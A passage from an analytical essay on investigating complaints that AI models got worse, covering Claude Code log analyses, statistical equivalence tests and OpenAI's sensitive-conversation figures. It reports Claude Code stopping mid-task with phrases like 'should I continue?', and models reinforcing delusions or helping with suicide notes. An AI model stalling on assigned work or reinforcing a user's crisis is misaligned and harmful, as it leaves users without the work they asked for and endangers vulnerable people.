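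This sensitivity is a drawback when investigating a complaint, because the test can flag a change too small for any user to notice. API tests also miss faults in the software around the model. In spring 2026, they would have correctly shown no change in Claude's API while Claude Code was deleting the model's reasoning.

### Daily trackers

Public trackers measure performance directly by running the same tasks every day. In January 2026, MarginLab ran Claude Code daily on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Pro for its tracker and reported a drop of about 4 points over a month.

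With 50 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error for one day is about 14 points either way, so daily changes mean very little. Averaging 30 days reduces the margin to about 2.5 points if the runs are independent. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cut the daily margin to about 2 points. But 50 tasks cost roughly $100 to $150 at API prices, so this would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

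Thariq of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This fault probably doesn't explain the tracker's result, because a three-day fault would have had to lower the score by 40 points on each of those days to lower a 30-day average by 4 points.

A tracker also covers only the situations its tasks create, so one whose tasks never resume a session would have missed the bug in resumed sessions.

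### The Claude Code log analysis

Users can also look for a decline in their own logs. The best-known attempt circulated on GitHub in April 2026 and drew attention through a senior AI executive at AMD, who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune. The programmer benvanik (2026) published the full analysis, which Claude wrote from his session logs, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers, from 30 January to 1 April, 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, such as file reads and edits.

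| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

In the analysis, benvanik blames shorter reasoning. Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning on 5 March, so benvanik estimated its length from the length of a signature stored with each block. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median reasoning length had fallen by 67% by late February and remained low in March.

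Cherny, again posting as bcherny, replied that only the display of reasoning had changed. This is a fair objection to the idea that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, but it doesn't explain the drop in files read per edit, because the logs recorded tool calls throughout. He named two changes that could have reduced reasoning, the lower default effort and the introduction of adaptive thinking on 9 February.

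The data have more serious problems. During the same weeks, benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, so the work changed too. The early period has only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the later one. The steepest weekly fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened in early February, during the period he treats as good.

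Most of February's API requests are probably also missing from the logs. The analysis lists 5,608 prompts for that month but only 1,498 requests, and a prompt normally produces at least one request. According to benvanik, Claude Code deletes old logs by default. The reported 80-fold rise in requests from February to March is therefore not believable, and the surviving early sessions may not be typical.

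A script written by benvanik to stop Claude when it used phrases such as "known limitation" or "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after an incident in which Claude had used it, and he apparently wrote the script only once these incidents had begun, in which case it couldn't have fired earlier. The total is also uncertain, since the counts by category add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

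The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Its evidence is that the ratio between the longest and shortest hourly median reasoning rose from 2.6 to 8.8. But that increase depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning. Without them, the ratio is still 2.6.

Anthropic's report of 23 April supported the general complaint that Claude Code had become worse for some users. Two of the three causes involved reduced or deleted reasoning. The report did not support the claim that hiding the reasoning was responsible. The hiding began one day after Anthropic lowered the default effort, so dates alone could not have shown which change caused the decline.

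Much of benvanik's decline remains unexplained. The earliest of Anthropic's three changes came on 4 March, after the February decline. He also said he used maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, so neither of Cherny's two changes should have affected him while he used those settings. The deletion of reasoning began on 26 March, only a week before his data ended. He may have had a problem that Anthropic never identified, or the changes in his work and the gaps in his logs may explain most of the decline.

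In logs from heavy users, messages written by the model can also look as if a person typed them. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that this can happen when one Claude Code session starts another. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors. But agents started by other agents made 26% of benvanik's requests in March, so his counts of frustrated prompts need a similar check.

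A proxy, a program that records everything passing between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, gives better evidence than saved sessions. *Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (2026) describes a user who recorded about 17,000 requests this way. A proxy would probably have revealed the bug in resumed sessions, because each faulty request contained an instruction for the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

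### Privacy, retired versions and cost

Privacy rules often stop a vendor's staff from reading the conversations they need for the early steps. An automated classifier can count cases without showing anyone the text, but it produces many false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 sessions have the fault. A classifier that detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 5,900 sessions, of which only 950 (16%) have the fault. The vendor can estimate the share of false alarms by asking a random sample of users for permission to read their flagged sessions, though those who agree may not be typical.

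Comparing versions is impossible once nobody can run the old one. A vendor should therefore keep each version for some weeks after replacing it, including the system prompt, harness and serving software, because the weights alone may not reproduce its behaviour. Customers can also save several answers to each of their important prompts before an update. Judges can later compare these with new answers, but only for prompts the customer thought to save.

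Repeated sampling is the main expense. Running 200 coding tasks ten times on each of two versions takes 4,000 runs, or about $8,000 to $12,000 at the tracker's cost per task. Checking reporting ratios and dates costs almost nothing by comparison, so a vendor can do that for every cluster and save the reruns for those that still look suspicious. It should also rerun the tasks behind any report of severe harm, since a rare fault may never produce enough complaints to stand out.

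## When an aggregate result does answer a complaint

A vendor doesn't have to investigate every cluster of complaints this thoroughly, because sometimes it already has an average that answers them. If users claim that a coding assistant now fails 10 points more often for everybody, and a sound test shows that its success rate fell by at most one point, the claim is wrong. Most complaints are narrower than that, and an average is a fair answer to them only under five conditions:

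1. The vendor tested the system that users received. In spring 2026, good results from Claude's unaffected API would not have cleared Claude Code. Even two compressed copies of the same model can differ. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compression methods, and in 5 of 8 comparisons the better method changed when Singh redrew the random sample of text that guides the compression.
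2. It measured the quality that users complained about. OpenAI's 0.1% figure, for example, measured how many people chose GPT-4o, not how much each of them would miss it.
3. The test included the complainants' kind of use in a known proportion. If resumed sessions make up 5% of a test and their success rate falls by 20 points, the average falls by one point. If the test contains no resumed sessions, the average doesn't move. If nobody knows the proportion, nobody can work out what a steady average implies for those sessions.
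4. The test was precise enough to rule out harm of the size that users allege. Otherwise a steady average may only mean that the test was too small.
5. Other people can check the result. The vendor has an interest in the answer, and minor scoring choices can matter a great deal. When Singh changed only the rule that picks out the final answer from one model's text, its score on school mathematics went from 23% to 57%.

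### Ruling out a decline of a given size

A vendor can't meet the fourth condition just by reporting "no significant decline", because a small test often misses a real decline. Researchers make this mistake too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had only failed to find a significant difference.

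In an equivalence test, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that nothing important changed:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin m, the smallest change that would matter.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the data rule out a fall of m or more.
3. Test in the same way whether they rule out a rise of m or more.
4. If they rule out both, the versions are equivalent within m.

This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end. Users rarely complain about improvements, so a vendor answering them needs only the second test, which is the non-inferiority test from the discussion of subgroups.

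"No significant decline" accurately describes two earlier results, but they rule out declines of different sizes. When accuracy on 1,000 questions rose from 70% to 72%, the gain was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from −0.1 to +4.1 points, so the vendor can rule out an average decline of half a point on questions of that kind. When approval fell from 80% to 78% with 500 ratings per version, the 90% interval runs from −6.2 to +2.2 points, so the vendor can't rule out even a five-point decline.

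With enough data, even a decline smaller than the margin can be statistically significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) distinguished accuracy drops as small as 0.3% from noise by comparing two models question by question. A vendor with such a result can fairly say the decline is small, but not that there is none.

If the true average change is zero, the number of questions that gives a vendor an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test is

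n = 6.18 × churn / m²

where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², from the 5% level and the 80% power. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found a median churn of 12%. At that level, a margin of 2 points takes 1,855 questions and a margin of 1 point takes 7,420. Singh presents these numbers as sufficient for the full equivalence test, but they would give it only 60% power, because the estimate has to stay clear of both limits. Lakens uses a formula that allows for this. It replaces 6.18 with 8.56, which raises 1,855 to about 2,570.

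The vendor should base the margin on the loss alleged in the complaint. If users allege that 5% of them lost 20 points each, the average would fall by only one point even if nobody gained, so a margin of 2 points is too wide to answer the complaint.

It should also fix the margin in advance, because a margin chosen afterwards can produce almost any verdict. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had set a margin beforehand. At one stage Singh used each source's largest reported change as its margin, and the number of claims based on too few questions rose from one to five. Singh later withdrew that count and applied a 2-point margin to every claim. By that standard, 10 of the 11 claims that gave enough information were based on large enough tests, so a missing margin doesn't mean a claim is false.

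### How much harm a steady average can hide

Even a precise average combines people who gained with people who lost. Suppose a share f of users lost at least h points each, nobody else gained more than g points, and the test shows that the average change is at least L. The losers lower the average by at least f × h, and the others raise it by at most (1 − f) × g, so

L ≤ average change ≤ (1 − f) × g − f × h

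Rearranging gives

f × h ≤ (1 − f) × g − L, or f ≤ (g − L) / (g + h)

Suppose the vendor can rule out an average fall of more than half a point, so L is −0.5, and the complainants say they lost 20 points. If nobody gained, at most 0.5/20 = 2.5% of users can have lost that much. If the others may have gained up to 2 points each, the limit rises to 2.5/22 = 11.4%. The table gives the largest possible share of losers for other cases with the same L:

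| Loss per affected user | Nobody else gains | Others gain up to 2 points | Others gain up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 36% | 55% |
| 20 points | 2.5% | 11.4% | 22% |
| 50 points | 1% | 4.8% | 10% |

An average is therefore a good answer to a claim that most users suffered a severe loss, but a poor one to a claim that a minority suffered a moderate loss. This limit accounts for the size of the loss, unlike the earlier bounds on the share of users harmed, but the vendor has to know g, which can't be worked out from the average. Sometimes the scale limits g. If all the other users already succeeded at least 98% of the time, none of them can have gained more than 2 points. Otherwise the vendor needs separate results for different types of user. A clear average gain also tightens the limit. If L is +1 instead of −0.5 and the others gained at most 2 points, no more than 4.5%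 of users can have lost 20 points.

Averages are the wrong measure for rare, severe failures, such as encouraging a suicidal person. A vendor should report how many failures it saw in how many trials. If it saw none in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of no failure in n independent trials with failure rate p, equal to 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If the vendor sees one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Both limits also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones.

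### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was facing accusations that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions and failed suicidal users. On 27 October it published estimates of how many users showed signs of such problems, and of how much an update on 3 October had improved the model's replies. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the numbers of people that Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

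| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People implied | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in inadequate replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Adequate replies in automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

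The numbers are large, but they are counts of users who showed possible signs of distress, not of users whom ChatGPT harmed. Some people fall into more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. These conversations are so rare that real traffic alone gives imprecise results. OpenAI therefore also tests the model on deliberately difficult conversations, because a test that every version passes can't show improvement. All three kinds of evidence showed improvement in all three areas. OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses, including that its clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of replies. Random disagreement tends to make two models look more alike, so the clinicians' figures may understate the improvement.

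OpenAI says that inadequate replies about suicide fell by 65% in real traffic, but its most important omission is how common they had been. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week. A 65% fall would still leave 42,000 inadequate replies a week if 10% had been inadequate before, or 4,200 if 1% had been.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement for delusions and emotional reliance. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old version was bound to score poorly, so a new version with different weaknesses would have scored better even if it was no better overall. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the model and to judge it.

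Critics wanted evidence over time. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates, and that it had warned that future figures might not be comparable. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, asked for reports perhaps every quarter in an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, and complained that the company had left out historical comparisons. OpenAI did give only a single estimate of the share of users in distress, but it compared the model's replies with those from August.

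A fixed schedule would also address another of Adler's concerns, quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. A company that commits to dates and measures in advance can't delay publication until it has a good result.

OpenAI had good reason to warn that its figures may not be comparable, because small changes in how it detects distress can greatly change the totals. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, it would add 400,000 people to a true count of 560,000. But whenever the company changes its method, it could apply both the old and the new detector to one sample of conversations to show how much of any difference comes from the method. The share of users in distress could still change because different people had started using ChatGPT, so the share of inadequate replies would be a better measure of the product.

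Later evidence from outside OpenAI supports its claim that replies improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model versions from several companies, using more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found the company's new model significantly better in simulated crises, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

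Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. But it ran only about 650 conversations per version, so by the rule of three, a version with no observed failures could still fail in up to 0.5% of such conversations. Models still helped with farewell notes and with fiction that might be about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies often contained both advice to seek help and the harmful material, so a test that checked only for the advice would have passed them.

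OpenAI's later figures don't continue the October series. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, reports that safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations, but this figure comes from a different test and again has no baseline. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. The failure in that title concerns alerts to parents, which a score for the model's replies doesn't cover. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that, in the same month, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers failed in five key areas.

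The October 2025 figures are therefore a fair answer to the claim that ChatGPT still replied to people in crisis as badly as it had in August. They don't show how many people still received dangerous replies, or whether fewer people came to harm. They also don't address the complaint from users who found the newer models cold, because OpenAI counts a reply that discourages emotional reliance as an improvement.

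### Rejecting the explanation without rejecting the complaint

Many complaints combine an experience with a theory about its cause, and evidence against the theory may not disprove the experience. Suppose a subscriber says that a vendor secretly moved her to a cheaper model and that her summaries now leave out important points. If the vendor's records show that the same model answered all her requests, her theory is wrong, but her summaries could still have become worse because of a new system prompt or because she started uploading longer documents. A fair reply would be that the vendor did not switch her model and has not yet tested summaries.

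The vendor might then test summaries for a large random sample of subscribers and rule out an average decline of more than one point. That would refute a claim that summaries had become much worse for subscribers in general. It would also make a widespread fault a less likely cause of her problem. She could still be right about her own summaries, so it would make sense to look next at her documents and settings.

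### Defending a tradeoff

Sometimes an update makes things worse for some people, and the vendor thinks the update is still worthwhile. This can be a good decision, because nearly every update breaks something, and a vendor that accepted no losses could hardly improve its product.

OpenAI's October 2025 update seems to have involved such a tradeoff. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, according to the OpenAI addendum. If we treat the two runs as independent, the fall in accuracy has a p-value of about 0.07. Comparing the runs question by question would probably give a lower p-value, but OpenAI didn't publish the per-question results. Many people would accept a few more factual errors in exchange for much safer replies to people in crisis. But the blog post that announced the safer replies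 didn't mention the errors, so its readers couldn't judge the tradeoff.

OpenAI's May 2026 announcement addressed whether a new safety feature made ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI reported "no meaningful user preference" between replies with and without the feature. It gave no margin or interval, so readers can't tell whether the test could have detected a modest loss.

Whether an average gain justifies a tradeoff also depends on who loses. In the earlier satisfaction example, 90% of users gained 5 points and 10% lost 20, for an average gain of 2.5. Suppose the vendor releases three such updates, for a total average gain of 7.5 points. If a different tenth of users loses each time, those users end up 10 points worse off and everyone else gains 15. If the same tenth loses every time, they end up 60 points worse off.

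A vendor defending such a decision should therefore say who lost, roughly how much, whether those users can avoid the loss (for example, by keeping the old version for a while), and why it considers the gain more important. People may still disagree, since no statistical test can determine how many slightly better answers make up for one broken workflow. But they can't debate that tradeoff if the vendor presents the average as proof that nobody lost anything.

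### Figures that would make a rebuttal checkable

Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should state a margin, test against it, report churn next to the average change, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the result for each question. A vendor answering complaints about an update would need a somewhat longer list:

- the exact version, settings and software it tested, and the dates
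- the margin it chose in advance and the confidence interval for the average change
- flips in both directions, based on several answers to each question
- the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of token use, cost and waiting time
- results by length of use, type of task and length of session, with the number of users in each group
- the number of severe failures and the number of trials
- complaints by category, which Georgetown Law also requests, with the number of people who use each feature
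- the result for each test question under both versions

Singh estimates that the last item, the result for each question, would fit in a file of a few megabytes for a few thousand questions. Anyone with that file can count the flips and run a paired test. Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything, since future models may learn the answers to released questions in training, and real conversations are private. But they can publish results under question numbers without the text, and let outside auditors see the rest. Simulated users avoid the privacy problem, which is why Transluce could release all of its transcripts and more than a million of its judges' scores.
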